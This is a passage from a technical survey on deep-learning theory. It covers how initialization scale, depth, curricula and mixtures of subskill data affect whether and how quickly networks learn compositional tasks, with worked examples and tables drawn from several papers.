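The scale of the starting weights can determine whether a network learns separate steps. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number x. Each operation was add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8, which made 16 ordered pairs. The training data gave the wrong answer for "subtract 2, then subtract 8", x − 6 instead of x − 10. The researchers left "subtract 8, then subtract 2" out of the training data and used it as a test.

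A network that has learned the separate operations should answer x − 10 on this test, while one that has memorized pairs while ignoring their order should answer x − 6. The favoured answer changed from the first to the second as the starting weights grew. With still larger weights, deep networks failed on new numbers even for pairs in the training data. The first solution requires storing four operations, the second ten unordered pairs, and the third a separate answer for every combination of a number and a pair. For each starting scale, the researchers tried nine learning rates and reported the best result for each answer, so the results are better evidence of which solutions a scale can produce than of how often it produces them.

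In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) left out both orders of the pair and varied weight decay as well. They drew the starting weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^−γ. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, their examples of the three solutions would correspond to the following scales:

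| γ | Standard deviation | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Individual training examples |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | Pairs of operations |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | Separate operations |

Stronger weight decay also favoured separate operations. To check whether networks computed the intermediate result, Zhang and colleagues hid the second operation. In networks that had learned separate operations, inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 30 − 2, produced similar activations. These activations had little similarity in networks that had memorized pairs.

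Small starting weights lengthen the plateau in the product model and in linear networks. The networks that learned to compose may also have taken longer to train, but these experiments compared only the final solutions.

The steps in the arithmetic task are also easier to combine than a chain of facts. Each operation adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so two operations amount to a single shift, regardless of their order. Random facts about people have no such structure, and the network still needs the second fact in its upper layers. But Zhang and colleagues found that small starting weights and strong weight decay together also improved generalization beyond arithmetic, on SCAN, where a network turns commands such as "turn left twice" into sequences of actions, and on COGS, where it translates sentences into logical formulas.

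## Hierarchical learning across the layers of a deep network

A lower layer has to learn features for the layers above it, which start out random. When every training example is a long chain of lookups, the lower layer gets no gradient through those untrained layers. On other tasks, the lower layer can start learning immediately because its feature, or a rough version of it, already helps predict the answer.

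### A rough feature and its correction

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, study targets that are sums of terms, in which the more complex terms have smaller weights. Their networks square the weighted sum that each neuron computes, so every layer doubles the degree of the polynomials that the network can represent. One of their examples has two levels:

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

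Here α is a small number. The network starts with the inputs and their squares. The lower layer squares sums of these, so it can produce x₁⁴ and x₂⁴. The upper layer squares sums of the inputs and the lower layer's outputs, so it can produce the terms in square brackets if the lower layer supplies x₁⁴ and x₂⁴.

1. At first, only the lower layer learns. It can't represent the complex terms, which have degree 8, but it reduces the error slightly by imitating parts of them. For some input distributions, its best fit is (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)². These features are nearly right, but each contains an unwanted contribution of size α.
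2. The upper layer uses the rough features in place of x₁⁴ and x₂⁴. Its version of the complex terms is wrong only by an amount of order α², because the error of size α in each feature is multiplied by the weight α.
3. The lower layer now has much less unexplained error to imitate. Its best fit moves to something like (x₁² + α²x₃²)² + (x₂² + α²x₄²)², which gives the upper layer better features, and the process repeats.

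Take α = 0.01 and x₁ = x₃ = 1, and consider only the terms with x₁ and x₃. The complex term is 0.01 × (1 + 1)² = 0.04, and the lower layer can't account for it properly. The rough feature is 1.01² = 1.0201 instead of 1, so the upper layer computes 0.01 × 2.0201² ≈ 0.0408. The remaining error is about 0.0008, a fiftieth of what it was.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the third step backward feature correction. Unlike in the product model, the lower layer has a strong partial signal from the start, but its feature cannot become accurate without the upper layer.

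A lower layer can also fit the simple terms perfectly and still have the wrong features. For example,

(x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 + (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5 = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴

but the upper layer can't recover x₁⁴ from these two squares. Extra neurons solve this problem. All such squares are combinations of x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴, so three neurons with different random coefficients are generally enough to recover each of these separately. The extra width gives the next layer more to work with, even though it doesn't improve the lower layer's own fit.

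### What the theorem requires

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this process can learn certain targets with many levels, using a number of examples and steps that grows only as a power of d, the number of inputs. For a target with L levels, kernel methods need at least d^(c·2^L) examples or steps for some constant c, and so do two-layer networks whose activation functions are polynomials of degree up to 2^L.

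The proof also shows how much more accurate the lower features become as higher layers learn. Suppose that three levels have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ignoring constants, the typical error in the lowest feature is about 0.1 after only its own layer has learned. It falls to about 0.01 once the second layer has learned too, and training all three layers can make it arbitrarily small.

This requires a large gap between the weights of successive levels, so that each correction is small. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that image classification has this gap. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of the images correctly, while increasing the depth from 7 to 8 added less than one percentage point. They also cite their earlier experiments, in which deep networks failed to learn hierarchically without the gap, even though a hierarchical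 network had generated the labels.

The theorem also requires quadratic activations, at least one connection that skips layers, and fewer features at higher levels of the target. The number of levels must grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is about 2.6. The training method is a modified form of SGD that adds deeper layers in stages, keeps training the earlier ones, and initializes part of each new layer with a matrix decomposition. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training one layer at a time could learn the same targets as efficiently, but they don't prove that it can't.

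### Freezing the lower layers

If lower features need correction, freezing them too early should reduce accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a 34-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They first trained the lowest nine convolutional layers alone, which gave an accuracy of 67.3%. They then froze some or all of these layers and trained the layers above.

| Layers frozen | Accuracy of the full network |
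|---|---|
| All nine | 69.8% |
| Lowest seven | 72.3% |
| Lowest five | 76.2% |
| Lowest three | 78.6% |
| Lowest one | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

The deeper layers added only 2.5 percentage points when the nine lower layers were frozen, compared with 12 when the lower layers could change too. Freezing one layer did no harm, so the loss came from freezing several layers that had learned to classify images without the rest of the network.

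In the last row, a penalty kept the nine layers close to their earlier weights. The weight vectors before and after had an average correlation of 0.965, so a small correction was enough to restore the accuracy. Because of the penalty, this doesn't show how much the weights would change in ordinary training.

In a stricter comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li trained each layer with a temporary linear classifier, then froze the layer before training the next. In networks of moderate width, accuracy stopped improving after about three layers. When they added layers in the same order but kept training the earlier ones, accuracy was nearly the same as when they trained all the layers from the start. The lower accuracy therefore came from freezing the layers rather than from adding them gradually.

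These experiments support the claim that lower layers need to adjust to the layers above, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation in the polynomial example. A block of layers that has to classify images on its own may also discard details that deeper layers could have used, which would lower accuracy in the same way. The experiments used only image classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ in transformers.

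### Finding synonyms by counting

The polynomial target contains the simple terms explicitly. In a classification task, the lower-level features may not appear in the label, but they can still correlate with it. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with the random hierarchy model.

The model generates an input from its class label. The label expands into a short sequence of high-level features, each of these expands into a sequence of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every label or feature has m interchangeable expansions, called synonyms. The expansions are chosen at random but fixed for the whole task, and no two features share one.

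Suppose that there are eight classes, three levels and eight possible symbols at each level, and that every expansion is a pair with eight synonyms. An input then has 2³ = 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

n_c · m^L

training examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In this case, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about one in 4,000 of the possible inputs.

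The formula closely matched the results for convolutional networks with L + 1 layers across a range of settings, and fully connected networks with more than L layers behaved similarly. Two-layer networks needed to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with input length. Deep networks also did badly when training hardly changed their internal features, so depth helped only when the layers learned new features.

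Cagnetta and colleagues derive the formula by asking when a learner could identify the synonyms by counting. Within any class, two synonymous pairs occur equally often, because the label affects them only through the feature they share. Pairs that stand for different features usually differ in how often they occur with each class, because the rules are random. A learner can therefore group the synonyms without knowing the higher-level features.

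In the example, the 64 possible pairs at each position and the eight classes form 512 combinations. With P training examples, each combination occurs P/512 times on average, and random sampling changes its count by a typical fraction of √(512/P). The true frequencies differ from one another by a typical fraction of √(mv/m^L), where v is the number of symbols. Here that is √(64/512), or about 35%. With 512 examples, the sampling error is about 100% and hides these differences. It falls to about 35% with 4,096 examples, and the synonyms start to become recognizable.

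Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues show that in a simplified two-layer network that takes only one pair as input, the first update for each pair depends on how often the pair occurs with each class. With enough data, synonyms get the same update and the network represents them the same way. Treating each group of synonyms as one symbol reduces the eight input symbols to four, and repeating the process leaves two and then one.

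In an experiment with the same numbers as the example, a deep network learned to treat synonyms alike at all three levels at about the same training-set size. The formula suggests that the higher levels need no extra data because, once the network has grouped the lowest synonyms, the remaining task has two levels and needs only 8 × 8² = 512 examples. The lowest level is the hardest to learn because its features have the weakest correlation with the label.

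These results are about how much data the networks need, not how long a plateau lasts, because the networks trained until they fitted their training sets. The link to real images is also loose. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 should require about 1,000 to 30,000 images, roughly what modern networks need, but they had to assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms.

### When one layer at a time is enough

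For some targets, the lower layer can learn an accurate feature by fitting the label directly, so it doesn't need backward correction. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) proves this for targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d Gaussian inputs and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a three-layer network needs about d^k examples, while a kernel method needs about d^(kq). With d = 100, k = 2 and q = 3, that is about 10,000 examples for the network and 10¹² for the kernel method.

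The network never sees p, but part of the label is nearly proportional to it. Suppose that g(z) = z³ and that p has variance 1. We can write

p³ = 3p + (p³ − 3p)

If p is the sum of many independent terms, it is approximately Gaussian, and the part in brackets is almost uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree k or less in the inputs. A lower layer that can fit only such polynomials therefore learns approximately 3p, and the upper layer only has to learn a function of one variable. If g(z) were z³ − 3z, the lower layer would have almost no signal to learn from, as happens for a single hidden direction with a high information exponent.

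Training has two separate stages and never returns to the lower layer, yet the test error approaches zero as d grows. Unlike the theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li, this result doesn't require the complex part of the target to have a small weight. The unwanted contributions to the lower feature shrink because p is an average over many terms. But the inputs have to be Gaussian, and p must have a number of terms proportional to d, none of which dominates. The weights applied to the input also stay at their random starting values, so the network learns p by combining fixed random features. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends the approach to several features.

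Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, also train the first layer. Their target projects the d inputs onto d^ε hidden directions, with ε between 0 and 1. It then applies a polynomial of degree k to each projection, takes a weighted sum and applies a final function to the result. Up to logarithmic factors, a three-layer network needs

- d^(1+ε) examples to find the hidden directions,
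- d^(kε) examples to learn the weighted sum,
- a number that doesn't grow with d to learn the final function.

With d = 10,000, ε = ½ and k = 3, there are 100 hidden directions, and the first two stages each need about a million examples. Learning a general cubic polynomial of all 10,000 inputs would take on the order of 10¹² examples. Once the first layer has found the directions, the second layer only has to learn a cubic polynomial of 100 variables, and a million examples are enough for that. Each layer makes the next layer's problem smaller, as grouping synonyms does in the random hierarchy model.

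Dandi and colleagues prove this for layers trained one after another. In their simulations, three-layer networks showed the same reduction in dimension when all layers trained together. Training one layer at a time can therefore be efficient on suitable targets, although it performed worse in Allen-Zhu and Li's image experiments. The difference may depend on how closely the best simple fit to the label matches the feature the next layer needs.

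### When the lower features don't predict the label

Depth helps much less when the lower features are uncorrelated with the label. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by choosing the rules of their model so that, at every level, each pair occurred equally often with each class. In the simplest case, parity with two symbols, the pairs 00 and 11 stand for one feature and 01 and 10 for the other, so neither symbol in a pair is informative by itself. Under such rules, deep convolutional networks whose structure matched the hierarchy performed close to random guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The effect was clearest with more than two symbols.

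In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) connect this problem to depth separation, where a deep network of modest size can compute a function that a shallow network would need exponentially many neurons to compute. They study fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n levels. Points in the remaining pieces are positive examples, and points in the gaps are negative.

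A deep network can classify these points efficiently by folding the pieces on top of each other, so the same few neurons can check them all at once. But whether training finds this solution depends on where the negative examples are. If many of them lie in the large gaps, a shallow network can classify those correctly, and a deeper network can improve on it. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, a network that can't resolve these gaps does no better than chance.

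Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in the second case, if n is large enough, the average gradient of a randomly initialized deep network is zero with high probability. The pieces around the smallest gaps are so short that no neuron switches on or off within them, so the network's output is a straight line on each piece. The positive examples lie on both sides of the gap and the negative ones in the middle. Tilting or shifting the line therefore helps with some examples exactly as much as it hurts with others.

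For a network with depth 5 and width 100, the theorem guarantees a zero gradient with 99% probability only if there are at least 43 levels. The smallest pieces are then shorter than 10⁻²⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't resolve over most of the interval. But the same tendency appeared in experiments with only five levels. Networks with five layers learned a two-dimensional Cantor set almost perfectly from 50,000 examples when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply when more of the negative examples were in the finest gaps. Most of the other fractals tested gave similar results, but for the Sierpinski triangle the distribution of negative examples made no apparent difference when the network was wide enough.

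Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that the result generalizes, so that gradient descent will fail on deep networks whenever the error of shallow ones is exponentially close to chance. Their proof covers only Cantor sets and a particular random initialization. The converse is false, since a two-layer network can compute a sparse parity exactly but may still take extremely long to learn it.

A lower-layer feature uncorrelated with the label can still get a signal from random layers above it, as in the three-layer parity network of Barak and colleagues. But the statistical query bounds on parity still apply as the number of relevant bits grows.

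## Training on easy examples first

A curriculum is training data ordered in time, usually from easy to hard. It can help when hard examples give a component no partial signal. Training starts on a distribution that provides this signal, then moves to the hard examples once the component has learned. One-hop examples provide the signal for the lowest layer in k-fold composition, and biased input bits provide it for sparse parity.

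*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a mismatch between training and test data helps learning, although it usually hurts. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a class of Boolean functions can be learnable from some training distribution but not when the training data match the test data.

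### How biased bits reveal the relevant ones

Suppose the label is y = x₁x₂x₃ and each input bit is independently +1 with probability 75%, so each bit averages μ = 0.5. When x₁ = +1, the label equals x₂x₃, which averages μ² = 0.25, so the label is +1 in 62.5% of cases. When x₁ = −1, the label is +1 in only 37.5% of cases. For an irrelevant bit, the label is +1 in 56.25% of cases whichever value the bit takes.

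For a parity of k bits, the covariance between the label and a relevant bit is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

With k = 3 and μ = 0.5, this covariance is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. It is zero for an irrelevant bit, and when the bits are unbiased it is zero for every bit. Bias therefore lets a learner test the bits one at a time instead of searching through sets of k. In the earlier example with four relevant bits out of 51, a neuron needed about 380,000 unbiased examples before its random error was as small as the signal. With μ = 0.5, measuring the covariance with a single bit takes about 100 examples.

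| Probability of +1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.0015 | 0.0000014 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| 97.5% | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Longer parities need a stronger bias, because a single bit predicts the label only if the product of the other relevant bits is fairly predictable. But if the bias is too strong, the bits hardly vary, so the network has little to learn from.

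### From biased to unbiased inputs

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, trained networks first on biased bits and then on unbiased ones. They proved that, for even k, a two-layer network can learn any parity of k out of d input bits this way in about d³k⁸ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent of d doesn't depend on k, whereas limited-precision gradient descent on unbiased bits alone needs d^Ω(k) operations.

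In the proof, one large step on a biased batch trains the first layer and reveals the relevant bits. The second layer then trains on unbiased inputs. The proof uses an unusual "covariance loss", which subtracts the average label and the average output. With the more common hinge loss, the bound rises to about d¹⁹ operations.

The method also worked with an ordinary squared loss on a parity of 20 out of 100 bits. A network that started on inputs whose bits each had a 97.5% chance of being +1 learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. A network of the same size trained without a curriculum still did no better than chance after 25,000 epochs.

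In the biased phase, the network fitted the biased examples, but its error on unbiased inputs stayed at 50%. After training switched to unbiased examples, that error fell quickly to zero. In 99.9% of the biased examples, at most three of the 20 relevant bits are −1, while unbiased inputs have ten on average. The network therefore learns which bits are relevant in the first phase, but almost nothing about the labels of typical unbiased inputs. When Cornacchia and Mossel removed the bias gradually, the error on unbiased inputs fell slowly, with no plateau.

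### The same examples in a different order

In these experiments, the networks trained without a curriculum never saw biased examples, so the training data differed as well as its order. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) used the same mixture for both kinds of training, with a fraction ρ of biased examples. Standard training drew batches from the whole mixture throughout. The curriculum started with only the biased examples, which can be identified by counting the −1s in each input, and then used the whole mixture.

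They proved that order alone can make a difference. For a fixed k of at least 6 and ρ of about 1/d⁴, a two-layer network with the curriculum learns the parity in about d steps. Without the curriculum, no fully connected network of similar size can learn it in fewer than about d² steps. With 100 bits, that means roughly 100 steps with the curriculum and at least roughly 10,000 without it. However, only about one example in 100 million is biased in this case. The lower bound assumes batches of order 1/ρ² examples and noise added to the gradients, so it doesn't directly cover ordinary SGD.

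A rough calculation explains the advantage. If a fraction ρ of the examples in a mixed batch are biased, the difference in correlation between relevant and irrelevant bits is ρ times as large as in a fully biased batch, while the random error is at least as large. Averaging out the error therefore takes about 1/ρ² times as many examples per gradient, which is 10,000 times as many if 1% of the examples are biased and four times as many if half are.

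Experiments with more ordinary networks fit this pattern. Abbe and colleagues trained all the layers of a larger network together on a parity of five out of 100 bits. With new examples at every step, training with the curriculum took the same number of steps for every ρ, while standard training took longer as ρ fell. When half the examples were biased, the curriculum did worse than standard training.

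With fixed datasets of 10,000 to 1 million examples, the curriculum reduced the data requirement most when ρ, the share of biased examples, was 1%. It helped less at smaller values, probably because the first phase had too little data. At ρ = 0.01%, a dataset of 100,000 contains only about ten biased examples.

### Targets that benefit less

The same curriculum had mixed effects when Abbe and colleagues tried targets with two terms:

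| Target | Effect of the curriculum |
|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | Clear benefit |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀x₁₁ | Helped only with the first term |
| ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | Hardly any benefit |

They suggest that the method mostly helps with the lowest-degree term. In the last target, that term has only two variables and is fairly easy to learn even without the method.

Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets for which no curriculum with a fixed number of stages helps. The label of a "Hamming mixture" is one parity if the input has few +1s and another, on different bits, if it has more. Suppose the switch comes when 37.5% of the bits are +1, and each bit in the first stage has a 25% chance of being +1. For large d, nearly all the first-stage examples are labeled by the first parity, and nearly all examples with unbiased bits are labeled by the second. The first stage therefore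 teaches the network almost nothing about the second parity, which it still has to learn from unbiased bits.

For any such curriculum, one can choose the switching point so that training with noisy gradients fails, as long as the number of bits in the second parity grows with d. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that changing the bias gradually would solve the problem. Training would then include a period when the bits are still biased but the examples already show the second parity.

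For any fixed bias, some target function is uncorrelated with every individual input bit. If all the bits average 0.5, for example, this is true of (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)(x₃ − ½). *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing a random bias for each bit. For any given target that depends on a fixed number of bits, all of those bits then have a usable correlation with it, with high probability. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn such a function from about d² examples, where d is the number of input bits. The number of examples needed rises steeply as the biases get smaller, especially for functions of many bits.

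They tested this on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, training all the weights together. The plateaus gradually disappeared as the range of the biases increased.

A similar shift works for a target that depends on one direction of a Gaussian input. If the inputs move by μ along the hidden direction, the target z³ − 3z becomes (z + μ)³ − 3(z + μ), whose linear Hermite coefficient is 3μ². For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the coefficient is 4μ³. Both are zero without the shift, so shifting reduces the information exponents from 3 and 4 to 1. In one of their algorithms, Cornacchia and colleagues train on shifted inputs until the neuron aligns with the hidden direction, then return to ordinary inputs.

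### Switching too early and forgetting

Low error on easy examples is weak evidence that a network has learned what it needs from that stage of training. In the experiments of Abbe and colleagues, 99% of the biased bits were +1, so a network could be correct about 95% of the time by always answering +1, without finding any relevant bits. They avoided this by training until the squared loss fell below 0.01, whereas the best constant answer has a loss of about 0.18.

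The product model gives a rough estimate of how much an early switch lengthens the remaining wait. With three parts, a first stage that raises each from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts that wait from 99 time units to 9, but one that stops at 0.02 cuts it only to 49.

A network may also forget the easy task if the final stage no longer includes it. In a parity task this matters little, because the same bits determine the label in both stages. In a Hamming mixture, almost no unbiased examples show the first parity, so training on them does little to preserve it. Keeping some easy examples in the final stage should help the network retain it.

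A curriculum can also produce a solution that works only on the final training distribution. *Learning through Internalization* describes transformers that first learned to track a state over 25 steps by writing out every intermediate state. Training then gradually removed the written states, and accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution. The paper suggests that the networks may have switched to shortcuts that generalize less well.

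Bias can also hurt training, depending on the rest of the method. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) finds that a one-layer transformer can learn biased parities from final answers alone in one gradient update. But in a method that supervises the intermediate steps, the same kind of bias always made training worse.

### Subtasks within one context

A language model can also meet easy examples before hard ones within a single text, as in a textbook. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, studied this with the function

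b^(a^x) mod 59

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. Each sequence used its own values of a and b, which the network had to infer from examples. With a = 2, b = 10 and x = 2, the answer is 10⁴ mod 59 = 29.

In the curriculum condition, a sequence might contain ten examples of a^x mod 59, ten of b^x mod 59 and then four of the full function. The control network was trained on the same kinds of examples with the same weight in the loss, but each sequence contained only one task. The comparison tests whether putting the subtasks and the full function in the same context helps the network learn.

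Both networks became fairly accurate on new pairs of a and b, but the curriculum network made fewer errors. It could usually solve the first composite problem in a sequence. The control network had no information about a and b at that point, so this part of the advantage comes from the context as well as from training. The curriculum network failed when the subtask examples used different values of a and b from the composite examples, so it must have been relying on the subtask examples.

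The layout of the sequences also affected what the network learned first. With four examples of each subtask followed by sixteen composite ones, it learned to infer the full function directly from the composite examples before it learned the subtasks. With ten examples of each subtask followed by four composite ones, it learned the subtasks first. Lee and colleagues could decode intermediate values such as a^x mod 58, which determines the answer, throughout the composite part of these sequences. This doesn't prove that the network uses those values, and the results come from only two random versions of the data.

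### Tests on language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) further trained six pretrained models (0.6 to 9 billion parameters) on arithmetic and logic puzzles. They compared random order with several curricula, using the same number of updates, and tested the models on harder problems than those in training. No curriculum consistently beat random order, whether the models learned from worked solutions or from rewards for correct answers.

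A model with 1 billion parameters was trained on arithmetic problems of one to five steps. Its accuracy on problems with at least eleven steps rose from 3% to 27% when the training problems came in random order, and to 28% when they went from easy to hard.

The parity results suggest a reason. Before this training, the model already solved 95% of the one-step problems and 39% of the five-step ones, so it could learn from even the hardest training problems. Easy problems were also common in the randomly ordered data. Mordig and colleagues focused on final performance, and they note that a curriculum might still affect how fast the model learns.

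Results from pretraining vary with the measure of difficulty:

- *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic curricula in Pythia models. The models went through the same phases in every case. The curricula made training more stable in small models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones.
- *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three successful curricula had used up to their best point and shuffled it. The shuffled data worked better than a random sample of everything, but not as well as the ordered data. Both selection and order therefore contributed.
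- *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated influence on training. In the best cases, this beat random order by 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa models and 4.6 for Llama models.

These studies measure overall performance or stability, not how soon a particular composite skill appears. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* points out that sorting text by difficulty also changes which subjects come first in training. Even a clear benefit may therefore not come from learning components in the right order.

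### When order matters

Order is most likely to matter when easy examples are rare and hard ones add mostly noise to the gradient. Grouping the easy examples then gives a component a much clearer signal. If every batch contains plenty of easy examples, the component can learn without a separate stage, as in k-fold composition with a fixed mixture of chain lengths. *Learning through Internalization* also reports that a single mixture of examples with few and many written steps may be enough, without a schedule for removing the steps.

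## Mixing subskill examples into the training data

Training data can also include examples of a subskill by itself. Only the parts that these examples don't train then delay learning the composite skill.

### A separate target for one part

Suppose that a share λ of the data rewards the first part of a five-part product alone. With a target of 1 for both tasks, the loss becomes

(1 − λ) · ½(1 − a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅)² + λ · ½(1 − a₁)²

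Early on, a₁ grows at a rate of about λ(1 − a₁), whatever the other parts are doing. The other four grow like the parts of a four-part product, but at (1 − λ)a₁ times the speed. If every part starts at 0.1, the waits are roughly these:

| Share of subskill data (λ) | Time until the parts reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 333 |
| 1% | 110 |
| 10% | 64 |
| 50% | 101 |
| 90% | 496 |

Devoting 1% of the training data to subskill examples for a₁ cuts the wait by two thirds. For larger shares λ, the wait is about 0.9/λ + 49.5/(1 − λ). The first term is the delay while a₁ grows, and the second is the wait for the other four parts, which lengthens as composite examples become scarcer. The best share here is about 12%, and at 90% training takes longer than with no subskill data. Giving a₂ its own 10% as well cuts the wait from 64 to about 23. The exact percentages depend on the number of parts and the starting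 value, so they don't carry over directly to real networks.

The calculation assumes that the subskill examples train the same a₁ that the composite skill uses. If they train a separate copy, the composite skill still has five parts to learn, but from fewer examples. With λ = 10%, the wait rises from 333 to 333/0.9, or 370. In a network, the standalone task therefore has to train the same component in the same layer, and produce output in a form that the next step can use. One-hop examples meet these conditions in the mixture theorem of Wang and colleagues, but simple statements of fact don't train the upper-layer copy that a second hop needs.

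### Prerequisite skills

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define prerequisites by their effect on training. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if an equal mixture of the two teaches B with no more total data than examples of B alone. This test is demanding because only half of the mixture is examples of B.

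One of their tasks gives statements such as "r = 1", "y = not r" and "b = not y" in random order and asks for the value of one variable. The researchers further trained a language model with 125 million parameters until it could find the value of the third variable in such chains. Training on an equal mixture of questions about the first, second and third variables took 35.9% fewer steps than training on questions about the third alone. Since only a third of the questions in the mixture were about the third variable, the model needed about a fifth as many examples of the target skill.

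They also found that mixing in related tasks helped with ordinary language data. One model was trained on equal parts of Spanish question generation, English question generation, and question answering in both languages. Its loss on Spanish question generation was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained for the same number of steps on that task alone, even though it had a quarter as much data for the task.

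Training on one subskill can help a model learn another that doesn't logically depend on it. In three-digit addition, a model learned the units digit in 32% fewer steps when half of the examples asked for the tens digit, although the units digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. As in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the way a person would break down a task can be a poor guide to which subskills help.

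Some ways of dividing the data don't reveal useful prerequisites. When Chen and colleagues grouped a set of instructions by type, almost every group helped every other, and balancing the groups improved the loss by only 0.007 on average over random sampling. When they grouped legal texts by source, hardly any group helped another. These experiments, from 2023, used small models and measured the loss or the number of steps to reach a chosen loss, not the length of a plateau.

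### Different tasks with something in common

Tasks can also help one another when none is a subskill of the others. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on sequences of input-output pairs from an unknown function. The network had to infer the function from the earlier pairs and predict the next output. The functions came from six families, each with ten inputs. They trained networks on single families and on combinations, with the same total batch size, so each family in a mixture of six supplied a sixth of the sequences. The table gives the average number of steps before the plateau ended for four of the families.

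| Families trained together | Parity of two inputs | Parity of three inputs | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

When the network trained on the mixture of six families, it left the plateau for linear functions after seeing about a hundredth as many linear sequences as it needed when it trained on them alone. All six plateaus ended within 3,200 steps, while the easiest family took 9,700 steps alone. The speedup therefore can't come only from the network learning an easy task first and then building on it.

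During the plateau, the networks already recognized which family of functions a sequence came from. They gave the best answer they could from the family alone, without using the particular function, and for parities of two inputs this was right about 55% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the slow part is learning something all the tasks share, and that training on several tasks together makes it easier to learn. To test this, they took networks that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another, and the second plateau was shorter.

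The researchers could not identify the shared part. Networks that had first learned a task requiring an induction circuit, an obvious candidate, did not get through the other plateaus much faster. Mixing also did not help every task. Adding sequences from random automata shortened the other tasks' plateaus but not the plateau on the automata sequences themselves.

Kim and colleagues also tried an uneven mixture, in which one of five tasks supplied half of the data and the other four an eighth each. The plateau for quadratic functions shortened from 10,200 steps to 2,400, and the one for linear functions from 2,800 to 2,000, so the mixture doesn't need to be balanced to help. But in the main experiment, the plateau for linear functions alone lasted 35,600 steps, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

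### One skill starting as another finishes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, mixed a composite skill with its own subskills. They trained a two-layer network with 50 hidden neurons to compute three parities of a 32-bit input at once:

x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄

The third parity is the product of the first two. The network started to learn it just as it reached perfect accuracy on the others. When the researchers replaced it with x₅x₆x₇x₈, which is equally complex but shares no bits with the first two, the network learned it much later, so the shorter parities had helped. The network has no further hidden layer that could multiply their answers, so the benefit probably came from hidden neurons that had already picked out the four relevant bits.

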